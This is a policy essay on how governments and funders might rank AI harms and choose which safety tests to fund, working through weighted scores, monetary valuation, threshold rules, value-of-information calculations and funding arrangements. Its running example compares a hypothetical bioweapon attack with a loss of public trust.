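V is the overall score, each v is a score on one criterion, usually from 0 to 100, and each w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. The guide is about choosing between options, so high scores are good. For a risk list, a high score can mean severe damage, and multiplying V by the harm's probability gives an expected score.

Readers can't interpret a weight unless they know the range it covers. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for government analysts, compares the problem to temperature scales. Fahrenheit and Celsius both include the range from 0 to 100, but a Celsius degree is nine-fifths as large as a Fahrenheit degree. Similarly, a car buyer may care a great deal about price, but if the cars on the shortlist differ by only £200, price should have little weight in the choice.

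In the example, let the scale for deaths run from none to 10,000, and the scale for confidence from no loss to several weeks' loss. The disaster scores 100 for deaths and the crisis 100 for confidence. An official who believes that lives matter far more than politics might give deaths a weight of 0.8 and confidence 0.2:

disaster: 0.01 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.8

crisis: 0.60 × 0.2 × 100 = 12

The crisis scores 15 times as high as the disaster. The official probably didn't intend this, because weights of 0.8 and 0.2 treat 10,000 deaths as only four times as bad as several weeks of lost confidence. For the disaster to rank first, the weight for deaths has to be more than 60 times the weight for confidence, or above about 0.984 if the two weights sum to 1.

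Changing the range of a scale can also reverse the order. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the disaster's expected score is 0.99 and the crisis's is 0.6. If someone then extends the scale to a million deaths to include pandemics, 10,000 deaths score 1 instead of 100, and the disaster's expected score falls to about 0.01. The crisis now ranks first unless someone also changes the weights. People tend to adjust their weights too little when a range changes.

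Swing weighting deals with this by having people compare stated changes in damage instead of the importance of abstract values. The manual describes a procedure for groups:

1. The group decides which criterion matters most when it moves from the bottom of its scale to the top. That swing gets a weight of 100.
2. Each person privately writes down how much another criterion's swing matters by comparison. A swing that matters half as much gets 50.
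3. Everyone reveals their weights, and the people with the highest and lowest explain their reasons.
4. After a discussion, the decision-maker or a few senior participants settle the weight.

An analyst then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the example, participants would have to say how much worse it is for 10,000 people to die than for the government to lose public confidence for several weeks. An answer of "a hundred times" gives weights of about 0.99 and 0.01, which rank the disaster first.

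Analysts often skip this step. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many who don't know the mathematical theory base their weights on importance alone. The British Treasury rejects that practice in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to its manual on public spending. The supplement also shows how easily a ranking can change even with proper weights. In its worked example, one option leads another by 85 points to 78.5. A modest change in the weights, with the largest rising from 50% to 60%, puts the first option behind, 82.5 to 83.

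On each scale used for a risk list, 0 should mean no harm. Analysts comparing options often give 0 to whichever option ranks lowest on a criterion. If they scored harms this way, the mildest harm on the list would get 0, and multiplying that score by its probability would still give 0, however likely the harm was.

Adding the scores also assumes that the trade-off between two criteria does not depend on a third. The Government Analysis Function says a typical warning sign is a participant who won't state a preference because "it depends". A participant could reasonably say this about lost trust, which matters more during a pandemic than in a year without one.

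The Treasury supplement tells analysts to avoid criteria that affect each other causally, which would make it hard to include both trust and deaths. The manual is less strict, noting that cars with better interiors usually cost more, yet a buyer can judge the interior without knowing the price. By that standard, trust and deaths can both stay, provided deaths caused by lost trust count only under deaths. The weight for trust should cover whatever else people lose when trust falls. Whoever draws up the criteria also needs to watch for splitting bias, since dividing trust into several criteria could raise its total weight.

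### A total in money

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection values a death at CHF 7.4 million and a class 5 loss of public confidence, which lasts several weeks, at CHF 2.7 billion. The expected losses are:

disaster: 0.01 × 10,000 × CHF 7.4 million = CHF 740 million

crisis: 0.60 × CHF 2.7 billion = CHF 1.62 billion

The crisis comes first by a factor of more than two. Changing any one of the inputs far enough reverses the order:

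| Input | Value in the example | The disaster comes first if the value is |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a death | CHF 7.4 million | Above CHF 16.2 million |
| Price of the lost confidence | CHF 2.7 billion | Below CHF 1.23 billion |
| Chance of the disaster | 1% | Above 2.2% |
| Chance of the crisis | 60% | Below 27% |
| Deaths in the disaster | 10,000 | Above about 21,900 |

Some of these changes are well within the range of reasonable disagreement. "Several weeks" appears in the Swiss descriptions of three neighbouring classes. If an expert chose class 4, the expected loss from the crisis would be CHF 522 million and the disaster would rank first. With class 6, the expected loss from the crisis would be CHF 5.2 billion, seven times the figure for the disaster. Experts could also easily put the chance of an unprecedented AI-assisted attack at 2.5% instead of 1%, because it is hard to estimate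 to within a factor of two.

The ranking does not change if we drop the assumption that the disaster leaves confidence intact. Even if 10,000 deaths also caused the most severe loss of confidence on the Swiss scale, valued at CHF 87 billion, the disaster's expected loss would be CHF 1.61 billion, still just below that of the crisis.

With these probabilities, the weighted sum and the total in money both depend on a judgement of how many deaths would be as bad as the crisis. The disaster's expected toll is 100 deaths, so it ranks first if the crisis is judged as bad as fewer than about 167 deaths. Under the Swiss prices, the crisis is as bad as 365 deaths, so the crisis ranks first.

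A total in money has a large practical advantage because officials can compare it with the cost of prevention. British policy reflects this. Officials may use weighted scores to narrow a long list of public spending options, but they must compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. The typical failure is false precision. CHF 1.62 billion looks as reliable as CHF 740 million, although the Swiss office cites no study for its price of lost confidence.

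### A threshold rule

Under a threshold rule, every harm that could kill more than 1,000 people ranks above every harm that could not, so the disaster comes first without anyone having to put a value on confidence. Several AI developers' frameworks contain thresholds of some kind, as do older approaches to safety. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal.

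The philosopher James Griffin distinguished two principles that could support such a rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Under "trumping", any amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. If lives trumped confidence, preventing one death would matter more than preventing the collapse of a government. Under "discontinuity", which is weaker and more plausible, enough of one value outweighs any amount of another. A single death might not outrank a political crisis, but 1,000 deaths would outrank any number of such crises. Both principles are compatible with measuring the two values on one scale, according to the encyclopedia, so supporters of a threshold can accept that deaths and confidence are comparable.

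The rule's main attraction is that a long series of scandals can never outweigh a catastrophe. But it can give strange results in three kinds of cases.

A rule that ranks every harm above a death threshold ahead of every harm below it can misrank harms near the threshold. Suppose an accident has a 90% chance of killing 900 people and an attack has a 1% chance of killing 1,100. The accident has an expected toll of 810 deaths and the attack 11, yet a threshold between 900 and 1,100 deaths would put the attack first. When experts' estimates for one event run from 500 deaths to 2,000, its rank could depend on which experts attended the meeting. Rankings also depend on whether incidents are counted separately or together. California's SB 53 applies its threshold of more than 50 casualties to a single incident, so ten separate incidents that each killed 40 people would never meet it. Using several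 thresholds, with stronger responses at each level, would make these jumps smaller, but each threshold would need its own justification.

**Very small probabilities.** If the rule ignores probability, a one-in-a-billion chance of 1,100 deaths ranks above a 60% chance of a political crisis. People could think of hundreds of such harms, and a committee that worked through them in order would never reach the crisis. Ignoring anything with less than, say, a 1 in 10,000 chance a year would remove these harms, but it would also exclude a 1 in 20,000 chance of ten million deaths, whose expected toll of 500 is five times that of the original disaster. Such a floor would also encourage people to split risks, since three versions of an attack could each fall below it even when their combined chance does not.

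Adding up harms in money works well for the one-in-a-billion attack, which comes to about CHF 8, but poorly for remote chances of much larger losses. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, or CHF 59 billion at the Swiss price, far more than either the disaster or the crisis. That probability determines the ranking even if it is only a guess.

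A threshold based on deaths in a single year or event can miss slow harms. If distrust of health agencies led to 200 extra deaths a year, it would kill 4,000 people over 20 years without ever reaching the threshold. Counting deaths over decades would solve this, but it would be much harder to agree on what caused them. A harm can also be enormous without involving deaths. Switzerland values a lasting and perhaps irreversible loss of confidence at CHF 87 billion, more than the CHF 74 billion it would assign to 10,000 deaths. A threshold defined only by deaths would never give that harm priority. Adding an alternative threshold for damage to institutions would include it, but would also bring back the implied trade-off that the rule was supposed to avoid.

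### Separate lists with protected budgets

A government can also put catastrophic harms on one list and trust harms on another, and reserve money for each. Officials then rank each harm only against others on the same list. Dividing trust harms into more entries cannot take money from work on weapons risks, because the budget for that work is fixed. Grant programmes that accept only proposals on controlling advanced AI already work roughly this way.

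This design needs the least data, since nobody has to compare a death with a week of lost confidence for each project. But whoever sets the budgets still makes that comparison, often without noticing. The last project funded on each list can be used to work out the comparison they made. Suppose the last CHF 1 million on the catastrophic list lowers the chance of the disaster by 0.01 percentage points, which saves one life on average, and the last CHF 1 million on the trust list lowers the chance of the crisis by 2 points. The split makes sense only if the crisis is about as bad as 50 deaths. An official who accepted the Swiss figure of 365 would move money to the trust list, and one who thought the crisis no worse than ten deaths would move money to the catastrophic list.

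When separate budgets fail, it is usually because the money stays where it is after circumstances change. A new defence might make work on biological attacks ten times as effective, or a cheap method of authenticating recordings might leave the trust team with little to do. Rules that stop one team from taking another's money also block sensible transfers. Regular reviews of the split would help, though frequent ones would weaken the protection. Separate lists can also leave out harms that fit neither list or both.

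### A profile without a total

A profile shows each kind of damage in its own column without combining them into a total. The Government Analysis Function calls such a table a performance matrix. It needs the same data as a weighted sum, except for the weights.

Some comparisons need no weights. If one harm is at least as bad as another in every column and worse in at least one, it ranks above it however much anyone values trust. Analysts call this dominance, and people can easily overlook it. In the manual's running example, a family choosing a toaster scores seven models on six criteria without noticing that one is at least as good as another on all six and better on three.

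Dominance cannot rank the two risks in this example, because the disaster is worse for deaths, while the crisis is worse for confidence and more likely. Each reader of the profile has to apply private weights that nobody else can check. One official might look only at the deaths, while another might be thinking of last month's scandal. Longer profiles make this worse, since one with 24 AI risks and ten kinds of damage would have 240 cells, and few committees would weigh them all.

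A profile works well alongside another method. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection calculates a total in money but also draws up an "impact profile" for each hazard and describes these profiles as the basis for planning measures.

The British Treasury combines four of the five designs in sequence. Officials first apply a threshold rule, rejecting any option that fails a minimum standard. They then look for a dominant combination in a table of red, amber and green ratings. If there is none and the trade-offs are complex, they may use swing weights. Finally, they compare the shortlist in monetary terms or by cost-effectiveness. The procedure is for choosing between policies, and British officials have not tested it for ranking AI harms.

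### Whether such harms can be compared at all

Some people would reject the 167-death question because they think deaths and public confidence have no common measure. Boot (2017) traces this worry about public policy to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that when policies serve different kinds of good, there seems to be no scale for judging which contributes more to the common good. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable, although Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) notes that the word covers a "jumble of loosely related ideas". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

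The best-known argument that such cases exist relies on a small improvement to one option. Joseph Raz imagined someone who cannot say whether a career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist would be better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but that seems wrong. The same test works for harms. Suppose a minister cannot say whether the disaster or the crisis is worse, and then learns that the disaster would kill 9,990 people instead of 10,000. If the two had been equally bad, the crisis would now be worse. Most ministers would be just as unsure as before, which suggests that the harms were never equal.

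One reply from philosophers is that the minister lacks information. Someone who knew everything that would follow from several weeks of lost confidence might find the comparison easy.

John Broome and others attribute the difficulty of comparing unlike harms to vagueness. "Worse than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and counting a man's hairs does not settle whether he is bald if he is a borderline case. On this view, either one harm is worse or the two are equal, but it is indeterminate which. Other philosophers have found many counterexamples to a principle that Broome's argument relies on, but the view has other supporters who consider it simpler than adding a mysterious new relation between values.

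Ruth Chang accepts that the three usual relations can all fail to hold between two things, but argues that the two can still be compared because they may be "on a par", a fourth relation. She imagines a series of ever less creative sculptors, from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. If a small step down the series cannot make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, then Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too. A similar argument applies to the disaster. A 1% chance of a single death is clearly less bad than the crisis. If adding one more death can never make the two harms incomparable, then a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is also comparable with the crisis. Critics reject the assumption that a small step cannot make two things incomparable.

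Philosophers have also argued that comparing some goods is wrong or pointless. In Raz's example, someone is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to treat companionship and money as exchangeable is part of having such a relationship. By analogy, a government that priced its citizens' lives might seem to misunderstand its duty to them. But Raz does not claim that companionship is worth more than money, so his argument does not support a rule that puts deaths first. Elizabeth Anderson argues that there is often no good reason to compare the overall value of two goods. Chang answers that some situations require such comparisons, and allocating a fixed budget seems to be one of them.

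For a risk list, these positions differ less in practice than in theory, because people can agree on a range without agreeing on a number. If everyone on a committee thinks the crisis is as bad as at least 300 deaths, the crisis ranks first, and if everyone thinks it is as bad as 100 deaths or fewer, the disaster ranks first. If their answers run from 50 to 2,000, they fall on both sides of 167, and the committee has no agreed order.

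A committee that cannot rank the two harms can still make a defensible choice. Amartya Sen's account of maximisation requires only that no alternative be better than the chosen option, which would allow the committee to fund work on either harm. But a series of defensible choices can lead to a bad result. The committee could drop a good weapons test for a trust project, then drop the trust project for a slightly worse weapons test than the one it started with. Broome argues that when the committee chose the trust project, it also committed to preferring that project to any weaker weapons test, so it should keep to that choice unless it openly disowns it. Written reasons would make this much easier for a committee whose members change.

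### Asking insurers to price imaginary AI disasters

Most of these designs need an estimate of how much damage an unprecedented catastrophe would do. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposes that the US government obtain such estimates from insurers. The proposal is based on the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Under that program, the government pays most of the losses above a certain level.

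Each year, in an exercise called a data call, the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and has insurers estimate their total losses and how much they and the government would each pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and release malware against a large cloud provider at about the same time. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and assumes that cloud service returns within a week. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, losses exceeded $240 billion.

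Participation has been compulsory since 2017 except for small insurers, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. Carpenter and colleagues put the programme's cost at $4 million to $7 million a year. They argue that AI war games already produce scenarios but not systematic estimates of loss, which insurers have the staff to make and are used to making. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind the proposal and warns against inferring future risks only from past experience.

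Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes could be global and set off further disasters, far beyond anything in a terrorism scenario. But they argue that an AI-assisted bioweapon or cyberattack would do kinds of damage that insurers already study. They also point out that insuring against terrorism looked hopeless in the autumn of 2001. The comparison with terrorism is encouraging for attacks but less so for loss of control, which resembles nothing insurers have modelled.

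An insurer can estimate a loss without agreeing to pay for it, and a government could copy the data call without the insurance scheme around it. The state of the insurance market is therefore a weaker objection than it looks, although there are reasons to doubt that companies can buy adequate cover. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes research finding that most insurers have not declared whether their policies cover AI losses. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. The think tank FDD (2026) told the Treasury that the terrorism programme does not suit even ordinary cyber risk.

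Missing probabilities are a more serious problem for anyone ranking harms. The Treasury's exercise assumes that its scenario happens, so it estimates the size of a loss but not its probability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents to provide figures on their frequency and severity. That would help with chatbot failures, which happen often, but not with attacks that have never happened. In the example, an insurer could refine the estimate of the disaster's damage, but the 1% chance would remain a guess.

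Insurers' estimates would also cover only insured losses. The terrorism data calls have covered property, business interruption and workers' compensation. If 3,000 of the 10,000 people killed in the disaster had cover worth CHF 500,000 each, insurers would pay CHF 1.5 billion for deaths, about 2% of the value of all 10,000 deaths at Swiss prices. No standard policy pays a country for several weeks of lost confidence in its government, so the crisis would appear in the estimates only through effects such as damaged shops and closed businesses. A government that ranked AI harms by insured losses would understate the deaths and leave out most of the loss of trust.

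## Choosing what to test next

A test is useful only to the extent that its result could change a decision, so the largest risk on a list is not always the one most worth testing. If a developer would install the same safeguards whatever a test found, the test is no use for that decision, however large the danger.

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning a test result before making it. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) calculates it by comparing the expected loss under the best decision available now with the expected loss after the data arrive:

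value of a test = expected loss of the best choice now − average expected loss of the best choice after each possible result

In symbols:

VOI = minₐ E[L(a)] − Eᵣ[minₐ E[L(a) | r]]

Here, a is an action, such as buying a safeguard, and L(a) is the resulting total loss, including the safeguard's cost. The test result is r, E is the expected value, and "min" means choosing the action with the smallest expected loss.

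### What a perfect test is worth

In the earlier example, the expected loss was CHF 740 million from the biological attack (the disaster) and CHF 1.62 billion from the fake recordings (the crisis). Suppose safeguards could completely prevent the disaster for CHF 300 million and the crisis for CHF 100 million. Both cost less than the expected losses they prevent, so without a test the government buys both.

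A perfect test would reveal in advance whether each event was going to happen. The government could then skip any safeguard it didn't need, which has a 99% chance of happening for the disaster and a 40% chance for the crisis:

disaster: 0.99 × CHF 300 million = CHF 297 million

crisis: 0.40 × CHF 100 million = CHF 40 million

The disaster's expected loss is less than half the crisis's, but the test for the disaster is worth over seven times as much. If safeguards against the disaster cost only CHF 20 million, the test for the crisis would be worth more, because the test for the disaster would save just CHF 19.8 million on average. The disaster would be no less dangerous, but the government might as well buy such cheap safeguards without testing first and spend the testing budget elsewhere.

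A test is worth most when the decision is close. If the safeguards against the disaster cost CHF 740 million, the government would do equally well on average with or without them, and a perfect test would be worth CHF 733 million. If no safeguard existed and the government could not block the model's release, the test would be worth nothing.

The disputed value of lost confidence doesn't affect these results much. If the government values it at anything above CHF 167 million, it buys protection against the crisis, and the perfect test is worth CHF 40 million. Officials who disagree widely about how many deaths are as bad as a political crisis could therefore still agree on which test to run.

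### Tests that make mistakes

Real tests miss some dangers and raise some false alarms. Suppose a test misses 10% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe cases. This table compares its value with that of a perfect test, in millions of francs:

| Harm and cost of safeguards | Perfect test | Imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster, 300 | 297 | 208 |
| Crisis, 100 | 40 | 0 |
| Disaster, 20 | 19.8 | 0 |

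The imperfect test is worth nothing for the crisis because the government would spend CHF 100 million on prevention even after an all-clear. The crisis would still have a 14% chance of happening and an expected loss of CHF 368 million. The test for the disaster also becomes worthless if it misses more than about 38% of real dangers, even when safeguards cost CHF 300 million.

The largest public laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology shows how easily a costly study can miss an effect. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the rest could also use leading AI models from mid-2025. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6%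 of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, the AI group got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is too wide to show whether AI helped, but it makes a fivefold increase unlikely. The result is therefore useful to a government that would act only on a very large effect, though it applies to the models tested and not to the stronger ones released since.

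### Findings that nobody acts on

Someone also needs the time and authority to act on a test result. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) argues that an evaluation has value only if a repair depends on it. In the company deployment it examined, findings arrived every two weeks, but the live system changed only three times in five months. This suggests that repairs were scarcer than findings, although the company may instead have bundled many changes into each release. Such a company might reduce risk more by hiring another engineer than by running another test.

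Developers can make sure a test result matters by deciding beforehand how they will respond to it, as they do when they attach safeguards to capability thresholds. Open Philanthropy points out that such "if-then commitments" rely on accurate tests. *From More to Better* (2026) recommends giving every evaluation a clear role in decisions, though not necessarily one that can stop a launch. For example, developers might block a release over a rare, damaging failure but use a weakness in one debugging task only to decide what to fix.

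The test must also measure what the decision depends on. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a framework for companies' AI projects, distinguishes the value of a specific experiment from the value of perfect information, which is only an upper limit on it. A trial that records an AI system's errors but not its benefits does not help estimate those benefits.

### Valuing research without pricing lives

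The calculations above assign deaths a value in francs. Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, avoids this for global catastrophes by measuring how much each option reduces the probability of catastrophe per dollar. Research is worth the most a funder could pay for it and still get as much risk reduction per dollar as without it. Suppose a $100 million measure would reduce the annual chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, and research would identify another measure at the same price that reduced it by 1.5 in 100,000. The research would be worth up to $50 million, because the funder would then spend $150 million in total and get the same risk reduction per dollar as from the first measure.

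In Barrett's main example, the value of research depends on which dangers are on the list. He compares tracking and deflecting asteroids, at $7.5 billion, with stockpiling a year's food for everyone, at $1.8 trillion. If the analysis includes nuclear war, stockpiling food is probably the better buy, and perfect information would be worth $2 billion. Without nuclear war, asteroid tracking is almost certainly better, and perfect information would be worth only $400 million. The inputs are deliberately rough, but the example shows how leaving a harm off a list can make research into the remaining harms look less valuable.

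Barrett's method treats every event above the catastrophe threshold as equally bad and ignores events below it. It could help a government choose between studying weapons and studying loss of control, but it can't help compare either with studying a loss of trust that falls short of catastrophe.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Charitable funders often compare whole problems instead of single tests. According to the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework in about 2013, for the project that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt later defined the three factors so that they multiply:

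importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved

tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources

neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra money

The shared terms cancel, which leaves the good done per extra franc. Suppose the world spends CHF 100 million a year on preventing the disaster and CHF 5 million on preventing the crisis. An extra CHF 1 million is then a 1% increase for the disaster and a 20% increase for the crisis. Suppose each 1% increase solves 0.05% of the disaster problem but only 0.01% of the crisis problem. Solving 1% of a problem saves 1% of its expected loss, which gives:

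disaster: CHF 7.4 million × 0.05 × 1 = CHF 370,000

crisis: CHF 16.2 million × 0.01 × 20 = CHF 3.24 million

The crisis ranks higher mainly because so few people work on it. The framework therefore accounts for how much other funders are already doing, which a list of expected losses leaves out. But *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework's users give this factor too much weight with little justification. A problem may be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it. And a funder who knew how much an extra franc would achieve wouldn't need to estimate neglectedness separately. The framework also depends on the price assigned to lost confidence, and it doesn't show whether a particular test would change anyone's decision.

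### Scoring research questions by vote

Health researchers have a method that needs neither prices nor probabilities of disaster. The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) introduced it in 2006. In its standard form, as Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, describes it, dozens of experts propose research questions and then judge each one on five criteria:

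- whether researchers could answer it;
- whether the answer would lead to an effective intervention;
- whether that intervention would be deliverable and affordable;
- how much disease it could prevent;
- whether it would make health more equal.

*Ideometrics* describes a scoring method that counts a "yes" as 1, an informed "maybe" as 0.5 and a "no" as 0. Organisers average the answers for each criterion, then average the criterion scores to get an overall score from 0% to 100%. Funders or the public can give some criteria more weight. Rudan reports that rankings become very stable with 45 to 55 scorers, but a stable ranking can still be wrong if the experts overlook the same problem.

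The method's main advantage for AI is that its criteria cover a study from question to practical use. An evaluation team could adapt them by asking whether a test would give a clear answer and whether anyone could act on it. But a simple average can favor a study with a disqualifying flaw. A study that scores 10% for answerability and 90% on the other four criteria averages 74%, which ranks it above a study that scores 70% on all five. The optional minimum scores that *Ideometrics* describes would fix this. Yes-or-no answers also obscure differences in the size of harms, since preventing a thousand deaths and preventing a million could both earn a "yes".

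Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues (2017), in *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, reviewed the first 50 exercises that used the method, in which 2,403 people scored 4,282 research questions. When a health problem was poorly understood, research that described it usually ranked first. Most exercises looked ten years ahead, which favoured better delivery of existing treatments, while longer horizons favoured basic research. An AI institute that planned only as far as the next model release would similarly favour quick tests over studies of public trust.

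A small group of managers usually merges the proposed questions before scoring, and Rudan and colleagues warn that the managers' wording can bias the result. They also say that no one has yet shown that the rankings influence funders. When 16 representatives of funding bodies assessed the top priorities from five exercises in 2009, their views often differed from the researchers'.

### Matching the study to the harm

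For weapons uplift, the main decisions come before release, but an eight-week trial for every new model would be slow. During the trial by Hong and colleagues, two of the three AI companies involved released new models. Developers could instead run quick capability tests on each model and occasionally run laboratory trials to check how well those tests predict what people can do. The trial suggests these checks are necessary, because models that did well on biology benchmarks gave novices at most modest help, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

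A government can take years over decisions about trust, which usually concern laws, public information or the design of products already in use. Long-running surveys are the starting point. In June 2026, 20% of Americans told Gallup (2026) that they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies. Nautilus' *The Vibes Have Been Off in the US for Decades* (2026) describes an analysis of two older surveys that also track confidence in institutions. Asking the same questions repeatedly can show that confidence has fallen, but not whether AI caused the fall.

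Field experiments can identify causes. The eight-week chatbot study by Velez and colleagues measured persuasion, but the same design could also measure trust. The team expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter its argument for or against a basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. A single laboratory conversation would not have revealed this problem. Velez and colleagues conclude that future studies should measure how often persuasive content reaches people as well as how persuasive it is. They also suggest a cheaper check. Covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so outside auditors could regularly send the chatbot the same prompts and look for a political shift in its answers.

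### Who should pay

A developer can greatly undervalue a test that protects other people. Suppose the disaster would cause CHF 74 billion in damage, including CHF 1 billion in lawsuits and lost sales for the developer. At a 1% chance of disaster, the developer's expected loss is CHF 10 million, so without a test it would not spend CHF 300 million on safeguards. A perfect test would have a 1% chance of saving it CHF 700 million after paying for safeguards, which makes the test worth CHF 7 million to the developer and CHF 297 million to society. Voluntary testing for weapons uplift is therefore likely to be insufficient. Tests for embarrassing replies need less outside support because the developer bears much of the loss.

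Developers create the risk of weapons uplift and profit from releasing their models, which is a good reason to make them pay for testing. But an evaluator who depends on a company for work may hesitate to report unfavorable results. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) argues that companies should fund independent evaluation without choosing the evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) also warns of rubber-stamping, and discusses industry levies, pools run by regulators and payment by insurers as alternatives. A levy seems the best fit for weapons tests, since it makes the industry pay without letting any company pick a lenient evaluator.

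From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits of catastrophic risks, which will create paid work on those risks. Kalkar and colleagues want independent evaluation to cover everyday harms too, and to examine AI systems where people use them. Some of them work for evaluation organisations that could benefit from this broader scope, but the gap they describe is real, because an audit limited to catastrophic risks gives nobody a reason to pay for a study of trust.

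Trust research is better suited to public funding, because the whole public benefits from knowing whether confidence is falling, and no single developer causes the fall or gains much by measuring it. But governments have a conflict of interest when research measures trust in government, so a research council at arm's length from ministers would be a better funder than a ministry. Public funding can also be withdrawn. NPR's *The potential consequences of cutting funds for behavioral science* (2026) reports that US federal funding that year had neglected research in the social, behavioural and economic sciences.

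Philanthropy can fill some gaps for both kinds of harm. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues. The biology trial's funders included Sentinel Bio and the developers' own Frontier Model Forum. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. But grants run out, so they are poorly suited to surveys that have to repeat the same questions every year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a similar case for AI testing, urging governments and philanthropists to support continuous evaluation as infrastructure instead of through one-time grants.

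### When the probabilities are guesses

Critics can fairly object that all these calculations rest on invented probabilities. Experts disagree widely about unprecedented events. In an older forecasting tournament cited by *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, skilled forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and specialists put it at 3%. People also predict test results badly. Before the biology trial, forecasters expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. The organisers assumed even higher rates, which is partly why the trial was too small.

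How much a wrong guess matters depends on the test. This table varies the chance of the disaster, with safeguards at CHF 300 million and values again in millions of francs:

| Chance of the disaster | Perfect test | Imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74 | 51 |
| 1% | 297 | 208 |
| 5% | 285 | 0 |

The perfect test for the disaster is worth more than the CHF 40 million test for the crisis in every row, so officials could choose between the two without agreeing on the probability of disaster. The value of the imperfect test depends more on that probability. If the chance of disaster is above about 3.7%, the government should buy the safeguards even after an all-clear, so waiting for the result would only cause delay.

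Anyone who funds one test over another is already assuming something about how likely and how severe the harms are, even if they avoid numbers. Barrett suggests starting with rough ranges for many risks, then doing more detailed research where it could most improve a decision. An agency could follow the same approach by publishing its ranges and checking whether it would prefer the same test at both ends. This would also make it harder for a developer to avoid an expensive test by choosing a low probability.
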